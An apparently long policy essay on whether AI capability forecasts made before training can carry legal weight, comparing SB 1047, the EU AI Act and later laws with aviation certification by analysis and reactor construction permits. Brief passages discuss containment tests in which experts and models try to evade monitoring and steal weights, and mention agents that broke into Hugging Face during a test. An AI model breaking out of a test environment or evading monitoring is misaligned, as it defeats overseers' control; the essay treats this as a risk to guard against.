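The February bill did not excuse a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination. A determination was unreasonable if the developer got it wrong by overlooking a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. The bill treated a problem as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and expert bodies, had identified it by the time of release. A developer could therefore be at fault for missing a problem that nobody knew about when it made the determination.

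The bill did not clearly cover a judgement that was reasonable but wrong until it was amended in March. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the amended bill, a developer that made an error in good faith would count as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

The 30 days started at the end of training, not when the developer discovered the error. If a developer finished training on 1 May and learned on 15 June that its model could attack power grids, it was too late to use this protection.

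A developer might never have found out that its forecast was wrong, because the duty to test a finished model applied only to models without a positive determination. A developer with a positive determination had a general duty to re-evaluate its model's capabilities and safeguards periodically, but no specific duty to check its forecast against the finished model. By April, developers no longer had to report the theft of an exempt model's weights as a safety incident, so if the forecast was wrong, the state might have learned of the theft only after someone misused the model.

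### The objections and the amendments

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the determination a "catch-22", arguing that a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it was safe, but could not train it until it had found out. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this misread the bill, which only required the developer to determine *whether* it could rule out the danger. If it couldn't, it could still start training after putting the protections in place.

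The committee was right about the text, but it expected that most developers could not make the determination before training. The exemption would therefore have been most useful to developers behind the frontier, who could compare their models with stronger ones.

Other objections were harder to answer. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, said that $500 million of damage would be extremely difficult to assess in preliminary testing. It also objected to companies "grading their own homework" and recommended audits by the Frontier Model Division or by certified outsiders.

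The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to the dates on the final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). These were the changes that mattered most for the forecast:

| Date in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Protection for errors made in good faith |
| 16 April | The determination becomes optional and is renamed a "limited duty exemption" |
| 5 June | The developer must give "reasonable assurance" that the model is safe, instead of reasonably excluding the danger |
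| 20 June | The exemption disappears |

The text of 16 April, by then called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also denied the exemption to any model with greater general capability than the comparison model. This excluded models that did badly on benchmarks but were otherwise strong, though not models that were weak in general and dangerous in one field.

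MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that the amendment of 5 June also stopped the bill from covering models merely because they were likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Instead, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. A developer can estimate both fairly well before training starts.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption for two reasons. In its analysis of the bill, the committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model "before it exists", and quoted the Chamber's catch-22 with approval. It also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated every model above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky.

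The second reason is stronger, because the first overlooks the comparison route, under which a developer could rely on tests of an existing model. *Thoughts on SB 1047* supports the bill but criticises the change, arguing that it made compliance more expensive without making anyone safer. That is plausible for a developer well behind the frontier, but less so for one close to it, whose forecast could easily be wrong by more than the gap between its model and the comparison model.

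The third use was also removed. The committee's summary of the bill listed a ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but no longer listed a ban on starting to train one. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that the ban covered commercial and public use, but that it was unclear whether it covered models used only in-house.

The final bill still required some judgement before training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) explains that developers had to write a safety protocol before training, with procedures that met their duty of reasonable care. Developers therefore had to judge whether their precautions were adequate, which they could do without predicting a score.

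Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He was therefore objecting to the compute and cost thresholds, the parts of the bill that a developer could forecast best.

### What later laws require in advance

The EU's AI Act relies on a forecast of compute. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will.

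The second trigger gives the Commission much more warning. In the first section's example, a 90-day run at 40% utilisation stayed just below the threshold. At 42%, the same run would total 1.02 × 10^25, but it wouldn't pass the threshold until day 89. If the developer worked out in the first week that the run would pass the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by about day 21, more than two months before training ended.

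The compute forecast is a little harder than this example suggests, because the Act's recitals recommend adding the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would leave these out, arguing that developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, which makes repeated measurement impractical. Their case has weakened as developers have come to use more reinforcement learning, since a developer may not decide how much to use until it has seen the pre-trained model.

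The AI Act also allows an exemption based on capability. A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. This resembles the exemption in SB 1047, but the provider has to convince the Commission, whereas a Californian developer would have certified its own judgement.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act published in July 2025, deals with capability more directly. Developers that sign it choose when to run lighter evaluations, using trigger points such as elapsed time, training compute or the stage of development. They also define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must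 leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and later improvements to the model.

The Code thus requires developers to forecast capability, but the forecast doesn't exempt them from anything. A developer gains or loses little by forecasting too low. The Code also doesn't fix the size of the margin. In its Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with the Code, OpenAI offers one example of such a margin, which is its practice of acting when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI applies this kind of judgement to test results, mostly before deployment.

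California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, requires published procedures for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, but not a forecast of capability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require a forecast either.

### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further reinforcement learning runs at the frontier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for deployment, because nobody can test the finished model before the run.

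Reinforcement learning has an advantage over pre-training here because it starts from an existing model. The developer can test that model thoroughly, with fine-tuning and good tools, and then predict only how much the run will add. But little evidence supports such predictions. The forecasts for language models described earlier needed results from about half of the run and were less reliable outside maths. No published curve covers hacking.

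A safety case for a frontier run would therefore also need evidence that the developer could contain a model more capable than it expected. The developer could test this by having experts and existing models attack the test environment, try to steal the weights, and try to evade the monitoring. It would also have to show that staff could stop the run quickly. The case would have to cover evaluations as well as training, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

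Containment makes the developer less dependent on the forecast, but doesn't remove the need for one. Defences that hold against today's model may fail against the next, so the developer needs an upper estimate of the new model's abilities to know how strong the defences must be. One solution would be to approve a run in stages. Each safety case would cover a limited amount of additional training, after which the developer would test the model and write the next safety case.

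### The argument for giving forecasts legal force

A legislature that wanted to attach consequences to capability forecasts could argue as follows:

1. The forecast concerns stated tasks that someone can test.
2. The forecasting method has a known error, and the law's safety margin covers it.
3. That error also applies to the new model's recipe.
4. People independent of the developer can check the forecast.
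5. If the forecast is wrong, the law provides a remedy in time.

If all five hold, the forecast is about as trustworthy as other technical evidence in law. Each is open to an objection.

SB 1047 shows the difficulty of stating the tasks. It defined dangerous abilities by their results, such as $500 million of damage, which nobody can test directly. A law could name specific hacking or biology tasks instead, but developers could then train for those tasks or avoid training on them, and a model could be dangerous in a way that the list missed. Keeping the exact problems secret while publishing easier examples would help prevent developers from tailoring their training to the test. Officials would also have to update the list regularly to cover dangers it had missed.

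The size of the error in forecasts made before training is mostly unknown at present, because the forecasts with published errors were mainly for tests of harmless abilities and for smaller models. A regulator could build a record faster by collecting forecasts from all large developers and measuring their errors together, but this assumes that one company's errors help predict another's.

Even a good forecasting record may not apply to the next model. Developers change their recipes because they expect the changes to help, so a law that accepted forecasts only for unchanged recipes would exclude most of the runs that people worry about. A reasonable compromise would be to require small runs with the new recipe. But the developer might have to change the recipe again during the full training run, as Marin did when its 32-billion-parameter model became unstable, so the law would also need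 a rule for when a forecast expires.

Independent checking is the hardest premise to satisfy because developers have an interest in low forecasts. A low forecast can save months of work on safeguards or make a run legal. The threat of perjury in SB 1047 might deter an outright lie but not a convenient choice of method. In the invented hacking example, a developer could honestly certify 21%, the lowest forecast from the three curves that fitted its data. The February bill also limited the civil penalty for a first violation to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, which is $20 million for a model that cost $200 million. Releasing such a model a few months earlier could easily be worth more than that.

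The best reply is to register forecasts and score them later. Before every large training run, the developer would give the regulator its forecast, its method and the results of its small runs. Outside testers would then measure the finished model on the same tasks. Registration has to cover every large run, or a developer could publish only its successes. The testers have to be independent because a developer could make a low forecast look accurate by testing its model badly.

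The value of scoring depends on what developers forecast. Suppose a developer privately believes that its next model has a 30% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold but reports 5%. If its belief is right, its Brier score will average 0.27, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecast (lower is better). But one result proves very little, and even if the developer underreported the risk in this way for five models in a row, there would be a 17% chance that none of them crossed the threshold and its forecasts looked excellent.

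Forecasts of actual scores would expose the bias sooner. If a developer predicts 20% and the model scores 40%, the regulator learns that the forecast was too low, even though the model is still below a threshold of 50%. After several such errors, the regulator could add the developer's average underestimate to the developer's next forecast, so that forecasting low would no longer help the developer. This correction would come too late for the first few models, and the record would build up slowly.

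Under SB 1047, a developer that discovered it had made a good-faith error in its judgement before training would have had to switch off the model and take up the duties it had skipped. This remedy works only while the developer controls the model. If someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them, other people can go on running their copies.

A law could allow for this by limiting which requirements it waives on the basis of a forecast. It might excuse a developer with a low forecast from filing annual reports, since starting them later would do little harm. The developer would still have to protect the weights throughout training and test the finished model before publishing its weights.

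## Certification by analysis in aviation

Aviation regulators have long had to decide when a calculation can replace a test. Manufacturers often prefer to calculate because tests on full-size aircraft are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. When a regulator accepts a calculation in place of a test, engineers call it certification by analysis.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Proof of Structure* (2014) that under 14 CFR 25.307, the US rule on aircraft structures, manufacturers must test a structure's strength unless experience has shown that analysis is reliable for that kind of structure. A manufacturer with a radically new wing therefore has to test it, however good its calculations look. According to the FAA, the rule's basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) applies the same principle to the forces that an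 aircraft meets in flight. Its rule *CS 25.301 Loads* requires manufacturers to check their methods of calculating these forces against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

### The Airbus A380 wing

An airliner's wing must withstand 1.5 times its limit load, the greatest load engineers expect it to meet in service. In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe upwards to prove that they met this requirement. One wing broke between the inner and outer engines at about 1.45 times the limit load, roughly 3% short.

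An error of 3% was enough for the wing to fail the test, and a regulator relying on the calculation alone would have approved a wing slightly weaker than the law required. Errors in AI forecasts are much larger. The model ladder for OLMo 2, for example, missed one model's score on ARC Challenge by 17%.

Airbus reinforced the wing, and the regulators accepted calculations, corrected with the test results, as proof that the stronger version would hold. They certified the aircraft that December without making Airbus break a second wing. This was a reasonable use of analysis because the test had shown where the structure failed and at what load, so the calculations only had to cover the last 3%.

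### Certifying a seat by simulation

Aircraft seats have to protect people in a crash. In one required test, engineers strap a dummy into a seat on a sled and decelerate it at 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity. They calculate a head injury criterion (HIC) from the strength and duration of the blow to the dummy's head, and this may not exceed 1,000. The load on the lower spine may not exceed 1,500 pounds.

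When the FAA proposed such tests for small aircraft in 1986, it thought there were too little data to let calculations replace them. It worded the rule so that this could change later, and it published its first guidance on simulation in 2003. The current guidance, the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), applies to families of seats that share their main load-bearing parts but differ in details such as the spacing of the legs. The process has five main steps:

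1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree what the simulation is for and how closely it must match the tests.
2. The manufacturer crash-tests a baseline seat, usually the one in the family most likely to fail.
3. It checks that the software solves its equations accurately, for example by dividing the seat into smaller pieces and seeing whether the answer changes.
4. It simulates the same crash and compares the results with the test.
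5. If the match is good enough, it can simulate modified seats in the family instead of testing them.

The first step makes it harder to excuse a poor match afterwards. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, peak loads must be within 10% of the test values and the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) within 100 units.

The FAA also distinguishes validation from calibration. A manufacturer that adjusts its simulation until the output matches a test has calibrated the simulation, which gives no confidence about untested conditions. Many of the AI forecasting methods described earlier have a similar weakness, because researchers developed them after the large models' results were available.

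The guidance includes an example with a seat 25 inches behind a foam-covered partition. These are some of the results:

| Measurement | Crash test | Simulation | Permitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration of the head | 82.3 g | 83.8 g | 10% |
| Speed of the head at impact | 38.5 feet per second | 37.7 feet per second | 10% |
| HIC | 700 | 650 | 100 units |
| Start of the interval used for the HIC | 144 milliseconds | 139 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |

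Matching the peak isn't enough, because a simulation can get it right by accident. In another of the FAA's examples, the simulated peak was within 0.3% of the real one although the rest of the curve looked nothing like the test. The FAA therefore also measures the error over the whole curve:

curve shape error = √(M² + P²)

M is the difference in the overall size of the two curves, and P is the difference in their timing. If M were 6% and P were 8%, the combined error would be 10%, the usual limit. The simulation with the nearly perfect peak had an error of 60.4%. The head's acceleration in the partition example had an error of 9.8%, so it only just passed.

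AI forecasts can also be right by accident, as when the OLMo 2 ladder's errors on Social IQa cancelled out. Before trusting such a method, a regulator would have to check the predicted loss and the link function as well as the score.

### The seat's safety margin

A simulated seat with a HIC of 999 would be under the legal limit, but the FAA wants more room because even identical crash tests give different results. It assumes a typical spread of 200 units either way and treats this as three standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 67 units. For a normal distribution, 95% of results fall below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations. The highest acceptable average is therefore

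1,000 − 1.645 × 67 = 890

In the partition example, the simulation had also predicted a HIC 50 units too low. The FAA subtracts this as well, which leaves a limit of 840 for later simulations. (It makes this second deduction for the older of two types of dummy but not for the newer one.)

A regulator could calculate a limit for AI forecasts in the same way. Suppose a score of 50% on a hacking test is the level of concern, scores vary across repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer's last forecast was 5 points too low. The highest acceptable forecast for the next model would be 50 − 1.645 × 4 − 5, or about 38%.

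The weak part of this calculation is the 5-point error. The error will probably be similar for a new seat in the same family, but a forecast for a much larger AI model may be off by much more than the last forecast was.

The FAA also limits how much weaker a modified seat can be than the tested one when a manufacturer relies on simulation. It measures a part's margin as its strength divided by its load, minus 1, so a part that can carry 1.4 times its load has a margin of 0.4. If an important part starts with a margin of 0.5 or less, simulation can justify reducing the margin by at most a quarter, for example from 0.4 to 0.3. The reduced margin must also be at least 0.1.

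### Seats the simulation cannot cover

The manufacturer can use its simulation only for seats and crashes similar to those it tested. A test of a four-legged seat doesn't validate a simulation of a three-legged one, and a forward crash test doesn't validate a simulation of a vertical crash. If the manufacturer significantly changes how the seat transfers its load to the floor, it has to run new crash tests. It also has to revalidate the simulation if it changes the software version or the computer.

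The FAA doesn't accept a simulation validated only against another simulation. SB 1047 as introduced was less strict, because its comparison route let one developer's forecast support another's.

A simulation may also match every test and still be unable to predict a failure. The FAA warns that if nothing broke or permanently bent in the tests, there is little reason to trust the simulation's predictions of when something will. Engineers can get the missing evidence by breaking small samples of material and then larger parts.

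The same warning applies to forecasts of dangerous abilities that none of the small AI models has. Testing a model on each step of an attack separately is the nearest equivalent of breaking small parts, though the model would also have to combine the steps.

### Take-off from higher airports

Aircraft need longer runways at high-altitude airports, where the air is thin. Manufacturers measure take-off distances at one airport and calculate them for others, so the FAA has had to decide how far manufacturers may extrapolate from those measurements.

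For older aircraft, manufacturers could test at one airport and calculate distances for any elevation from sea level to 8,000 feet. The FAA (1964) reported that years of experience gave no particular reason to doubt the method, but it reduced the range of elevations when turbine-powered aircraft arrived because their designs had many new features. The method's good record applied to the older designs, much as the record of an AI forecast applies to the training recipe behind it.

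According to the FAA's 2018 flight test guide, manufacturers could generally calculate take-off distances for airports up to 6,000 feet above the test airport and 3,000 feet below it. Beyond those limits, they had to add 2% to the distance for every further 1,000 feet. Suppose a manufacturer tested at 1,000 feet and wanted approval for an airport at 10,000 feet. That airport is 9,000 feet higher, which is 3,000 feet over the limit, so the manufacturer would have to add 6%. A calculated distance of 2,500 metres would become 2,650.

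The FAA has since dropped the penalty for manufacturers that can show that they predict engine performance accurately. The FAA's *Proposed Revisions to Advisory Circular 25-7A, Flight Test Guide* (2001) explains that an aircraft's basic aerodynamics hardly change with altitude, so the accuracy of the calculation depends mainly on the engines. Manufacturers can typically extend their engine data only 3,000 feet above the highest altitude they measured. They can collect some of these data at a lower airport by running the engines above their normal power, which imitates the settings needed higher up. (Hints and fine-tuning serve a similar purpose when small AI models stand in for larger ones.)

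According to the proposal, regulators also hadn't always applied the old limits strictly. Some manufacturers had gone beyond 6,000 feet without a penalty because they had good engine models and experience from earlier aircraft.

### Comparing 6,000 feet with a factor of four

Like the 6,000-foot limit, a fourfold limit on effective compute restricts how far someone can go from the last test. But an airport's elevation is easy to measure, whereas a developer and a regulator might disagree about whether a model's effective compute had passed the limit.

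Beyond the limit, the developers' policies required new tests, while the FAA allowed the manufacturer to continue with a growing penalty. A penalty could work for AI forecasts too, but it might have to be very large. In the invented hacking example, the planned run used 100 times the compute of the largest small run. If the first fourfold increase carried no penalty, a factor of 25 would remain, or about 4.6 doublings. The central forecast was 27%, and the upper end of the 95% prediction interval was 60%. To reach that upper end, the penalty would have to add 0.3 to the log-odds for every doubling, which is more than the fitted line's own rise of 0.24 per doubling.

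When a manufacturer wants to certify a heavier version of an existing aircraft, the FAA lets it extend many of its old test results to a weight 5% above the heaviest it tested. The manufacturer can't count the 5% from the heaviest weight it has certified, so the limit doesn't rise with each new version. If it tested at 100 tonnes, it can go to 105, but it can't use that approval to reach 110 for the next version. Under a similar rule, AI developers would have to measure each fourfold increase in effective compute from the last model they fully tested.

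The FAA eventually moved away from its fixed limits because it had learned which part of the calculation caused most of the error and could ask manufacturers to verify that part. The AI developers also gave up their fixed limits, but their measurement problems were still unsolved. Aviation's example therefore supports dropping a crude limit only when something better can replace it.

### Simulation at speeds too dangerous to test

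The FAA still prefers flight tests, but accepts simulation in some cases where a flight would be too risky or the right conditions too hard to find. It requires the simulation to be more accurate as the predicted result gets closer to breaking a rule. For AI, a rough forecast could likewise be good enough for a model far below a capability threshold but not for one just under it.

NASA published a guide to certification by analysis in 2021, and the FAA has since drafted a further use for the method. When a company adds something to the outside of an airliner, the change may disturb the airflow and make the aircraft shake at high speed. Until now, a company that used calculations to show this would not happen also had to fly the aircraft at its highest permitted dive speed. A draft change to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* would let a validated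 simulation of the airflow replace the dive. The company would still have to fly the aircraft at speeds up to the maximum for everyday operation.

The draft requires the company to agree on its validation cases with the FAA in advance. These must include the effects that could cause trouble, such as shock waves. If the modified aircraft shows none of these effects, the company has to test the simulation on another design that does, because a simulation that has only predicted smooth airflow correctly might be unable to predict anything else.

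An AI regulator could demand the same of a forecasting method by testing it on harmless abilities that appeared suddenly in past models. Accurate forecasts of steadily improving benchmark scores would not count as evidence that the method can predict a jump.

### What carries over to AI

If a seat manufacturer can't validate its simulation, it can build the seat and crash-test it. Aviation regulators can therefore reject a weak calculation with little burden on anyone but the manufacturer. An AI developer can't test a model before training it, so a regulator that rejects the developer's forecast has to stop the run or rely on other protections.

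Aviation engineers also start from known physics. A crash simulation uses the laws of motion and the measured properties of metal, foam and seat belts, so engineers have reason to expect it to work for a slightly different seat. AI forecasters have no comparable theory of how much hacking ability a model with a given loss should have.

Bounded design families carry over better to AI. A regulator could define a family of models by their architecture, data mix and post-training methods, and accept forecasts only for models within it. A run with a changed training recipe would fall outside the family, just as a seat with a new floor attachment falls outside its own.

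Repeated tests are affordable for aircraft seats and small AI models but not for the largest models, so a regulator would have to assume that large training runs vary about as much as small ones.

Independent review doesn't depend on physics, and AI regulators could adopt it now. The FAA agrees on the acceptable error before the work starts, receives the test data, and can ask the manufacturer for evidence to support its explanation of any mismatch. METR had some of this access during its investigation at Anthropic, but no power to withhold approval. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't set an acceptable error for the forecasts it requires. If it did, developers and regulators would at least have a record of how often the forecasts failed.

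## Reactor construction permits

US law lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide provisionally whether a nuclear power plant may run, based on a preliminary design, and make a final decision when the plant is ready. It does so because a plant takes years and often billions of dollars to build, and few companies would start without some sign that the regulator will let it run. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can fly a prototype before asking for approval.

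### The two-step route

A company applies for a construction permit, builds the plant, and then applies for an operating licence. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024), 92 of the reactors then operating in the US got their licences this way.

The first application contains a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the site, the design and how the plant would cope with accidents. The engineers haven't finished the design, so some questions are still open. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.35, the NRC can issue the permit anyway if it finds that:

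1. The company has described the design, including its main engineering criteria and safety features.
2. Any missing information can reasonably wait, and the company will supply it in its final safety analysis.
3. The company has identified the safety features that still need research and has a research programme reasonably designed to settle the open questions.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the company will settle them by the latest completion date, and that it can build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

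The last finding is a forecast about the research and the finished plant. The permit doesn't approve any part of the design unless the company asks for that approval. Before the plant can run, the NRC must find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of public safety.

### Fermi 1

The first contested case under this system concerned Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. Fast breeders produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, gave the Power Reactor Development Company a provisional permit in 1956, although its safety advisers had been noncommittal at best. Three labour unions objected, arguing that the AEC had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation, and an appeals court agreed.

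The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). It held that the AEC could postpone its definitive safety finding until the company applied to run the reactor. To issue the construction permit, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run safely at that site. The Court reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly, so engineers might solve problems during construction that had seemed insoluble beforehand.

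The Court also held the company to the risk it had taken of losing everything it had invested. The AEC had no authority to consider the money already spent when it decided on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, doubted that a regulator could ignore what a company had already spent. Once millions had been invested, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. He also pointed to the AEC's own finding that it had not yet been established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

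The AEC later licensed the reactor. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The reactor was running far below full power, which probably limited the damage.

The accident is better evidence for raising the power in steps than for requiring a stricter safety finding, because raising it in steps helps even when nobody has predicted the particular fault. A stricter finding in 1956 would have prevented the accident only if somebody had foreseen the blockage, so the accident doesn't settle the dispute between the majority and the dissent.

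### The combined licence

Power companies disliked the two-step route for the opposite reason. Their witnesses had complained to Congress in the 1950s that a company could spend heavily on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it.

The NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) created an alternative, known as Part 52. The company presents an essentially complete design and receives one licence for construction and operation. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, and the acceptance criteria for passing them. The company must show that the plant meets these criteria before loading fuel.

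According to an NRC paper on the rule, a member of the public can get a hearing after construction only by first showing evidence that the plant fails one of the criteria. Anyone who thinks the criteria themselves are too weak must use a separate petition process.

Fixing the criteria in advance partly answers Douglas's concern, since a regulator under pressure can't quietly lower the standard for a finished plant. But it also makes an error in the criteria harder to correct. The combined licence suits standard designs, and the Federal Register (2007) lists four that the NRC had certified by then. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to use the combined licence.

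Companies with newer designs have gone back to two steps. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that a small reactor in Tennessee received a construction permit in September. In November, the NRC (2026) issued a permit for four gas-cooled units in Texas, its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor. A frontier training run is more like these projects than like Vogtle, because developers usually change the recipe from one model to the next.

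### Pessimistic and realistic calculations

Both routes rely on calculations of accidents that nobody would deliberately cause in a working plant. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so an emergency system has to cool it. Under 10 CFR 50.46, the fuel's metal casing must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

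The rule lets a company choose between two kinds of calculation, one of which is deliberately pessimistic. *Appendix K to Part 50*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the assumptions for that calculation, such as that the reactor had been running continuously at no less than 1.02 times its licensed power. If the fuel stays cool enough even under these assumptions, the regulator has some confidence in the real plant.

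The other kind, a best-estimate calculation, describes the accident as realistically as possible. The company must compare its method with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the result, and show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits.

Pessimistic calculations are easier to check, but they don't show how large the safety margin is. In the invented hacking example, the central forecast for the planned model was 27%. A pessimistic forecaster could assume the steepest slope that the small runs allowed, 1.2 instead of 0.8, which raises the forecast to 55%. Adding the gain of 1.2 in log-odds from better elicitation raises it to 80%. A regulator could reasonably prepare for a model that scores 80%, but the calculation doesn't show how likely that score is.

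### Why 59 runs are enough

The rule for best-estimate calculations doesn't specify a number for "high". Engineers commonly use a standard called 95/95, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes fall below a stated value.

Engineers can meet this standard with only 59 simulations. In each one, a computer draws every uncertain input at random from its likely range, including the reactor's power and how fast heat leaves the fuel, and calculates the highest temperature the casing reaches. The engineers then report the highest of the 59 results.

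Call the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below T. Each run has a 95% chance of staying below T. The highest of the 59 results is below T only if all the runs are, and the chance of that is

0.95^59 = 0.0485

The probability that the highest result is at or above T is therefore just over 95%. With 58 runs, the chance that all of them stay below T is 0.0510, slightly above the 0.05 limit. If the highest of 59 results is 2,050°F, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would stay at or below 2,050°F.

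The calculation works whatever the shape of the distribution and however many inputs are uncertain. Stricter standards need more runs:

| Share of outcomes covered | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 29 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

The company has to decide the number of runs beforehand and report every one. If it ran five sets of 59 and reported only the set with the lowest maximum, the chance that the maximum was too low would rise from 5% to 22%.

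A larger problem is that the 59 runs cover only the uncertainties that the engineers put into the model. Every run uses the same equations, so if the program doesn't allow for loose metal blocking the coolant, no number of runs will include an accident like the one at Fermi 1. This is why the rule also requires comparisons with experiments.

An AI developer could use the same method by drawing 59 plausible sets of constants for its forecasting formula and reporting the highest predicted score. Like a prediction interval, that score might not account for an error in the formula itself or the effect of a new training recipe.

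### Kemmerer

King (2025) noted in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* that the rule on emergency cooling covers only reactors cooled by ordinary water. The NRC's staff was recommending a permit for a sodium-cooled fast reactor that TerraPower plans to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It would use the same coolant as Fermi 1, and the staff had to exempt it from parts of the rules written for other designs.

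The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) authorised the permit on 4 March and stressed that this did not approve the design. One of the largest uncertainties concerns the heat exchangers that transfer heat from liquid sodium to molten salt. A leak could cause the sodium and salt to react. TerraPower intends to design the exchangers to prevent a dangerous reaction, but it needs to do more research first. The NRC's *Construction Permit No. CPAR-1*, issued five days later, requires yearly reports on that research, with the first due by the end of 2026. The permit expires on 28 February 2031, the latest date for completing the plant.

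Other questions also remain open until the operating licence stage. Sodium can burn when it leaks into air, and protection against such fires depends on the final layout. The preliminary risk assessment covers failures inside the plant but not earthquakes, fires, floods or high winds.

The staff didn't yet have an estimate of how likely earthquake damage was, so they examined what would happen if several systems failed at once, and estimated the radiation doses with nothing in place to reduce them. As a result, TerraPower's subsidiary strengthened its plans for some equipment and sodium pipes. A regulator who can't get a reliable forecast of a model's hacking ability could likewise assume the model has the ability and check whether the safeguards would hold.

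Douglas's worry still applies. According to Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026), the US government has offered up to $2 billion towards the project, so a refusal in 2031 would embarrass the government as well as the company. The yearly reports somewhat reduce the pressure to approve, because the NRC can raise a problem while it is still fairly cheap to fix. The permit also requires quality staff to be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule.

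### Part 53

Three weeks after authorising the Kemmerer permit, the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary licensing route open to all types of commercial reactor. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 gives a central role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. Under the older rules, these estimates mostly supplemented other requirements.

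Part 53 keeps the provisional step. Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333*, a copy of the new rule, repeats the findings on missing information, research and reasonable assurance almost word for word. The NRC has therefore given calculations more weight without letting them replace the final decision.

Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 to revise all three routes, with a final version expected around the end of the year. In October, the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* (2026) reports that a company reusing the data must identify every difference from the demonstration reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. AI developers could follow the same rule when they use an earlier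 model's results to support a forecast for a new one.

### A provisional permit for a training run

A two-step law for AI would let a developer start a training run on a tentative judgement, but would require a second decision before anyone used the model. The first permit could borrow most of its contents from reactor law:

| Reactor permit | Possible training permit |
|---|---|
| Description of the design | Planned compute, data, architecture and post-training |
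| Preliminary safety analysis | Forecast scores on dangerous tasks, with prediction intervals, and a plan for containing the model |
| Research programme for open questions | Research on elicitation, missing tests and unproven safeguards |
| Latest completion date | An expiry date and a limit on training compute |
| Yearly research reports | Test results at each checkpoint |

The developer would have to finish the research by a fixed point in the training run, such as the start of reinforcement learning with tools. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before reinforcement learning would put a decision at about the same point.

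Several tests would then stand between training and general use:

1. At each checkpoint, the developer compares the model's scores with the forecast. A score above the prediction interval suspends the permit until the developer can explain it.
2. After training, independent testers examine the model in isolation, with fine-tuning and good tools. They use acceptance criteria that the regulator fixed before the run.
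3. Outside experts attack the safeguards and try to steal a harmless file protected in the same way as the weights.
4. The developer gives a small group of staff access, then more staff, then the public, as Fermi 1 had to raise its power in steps.

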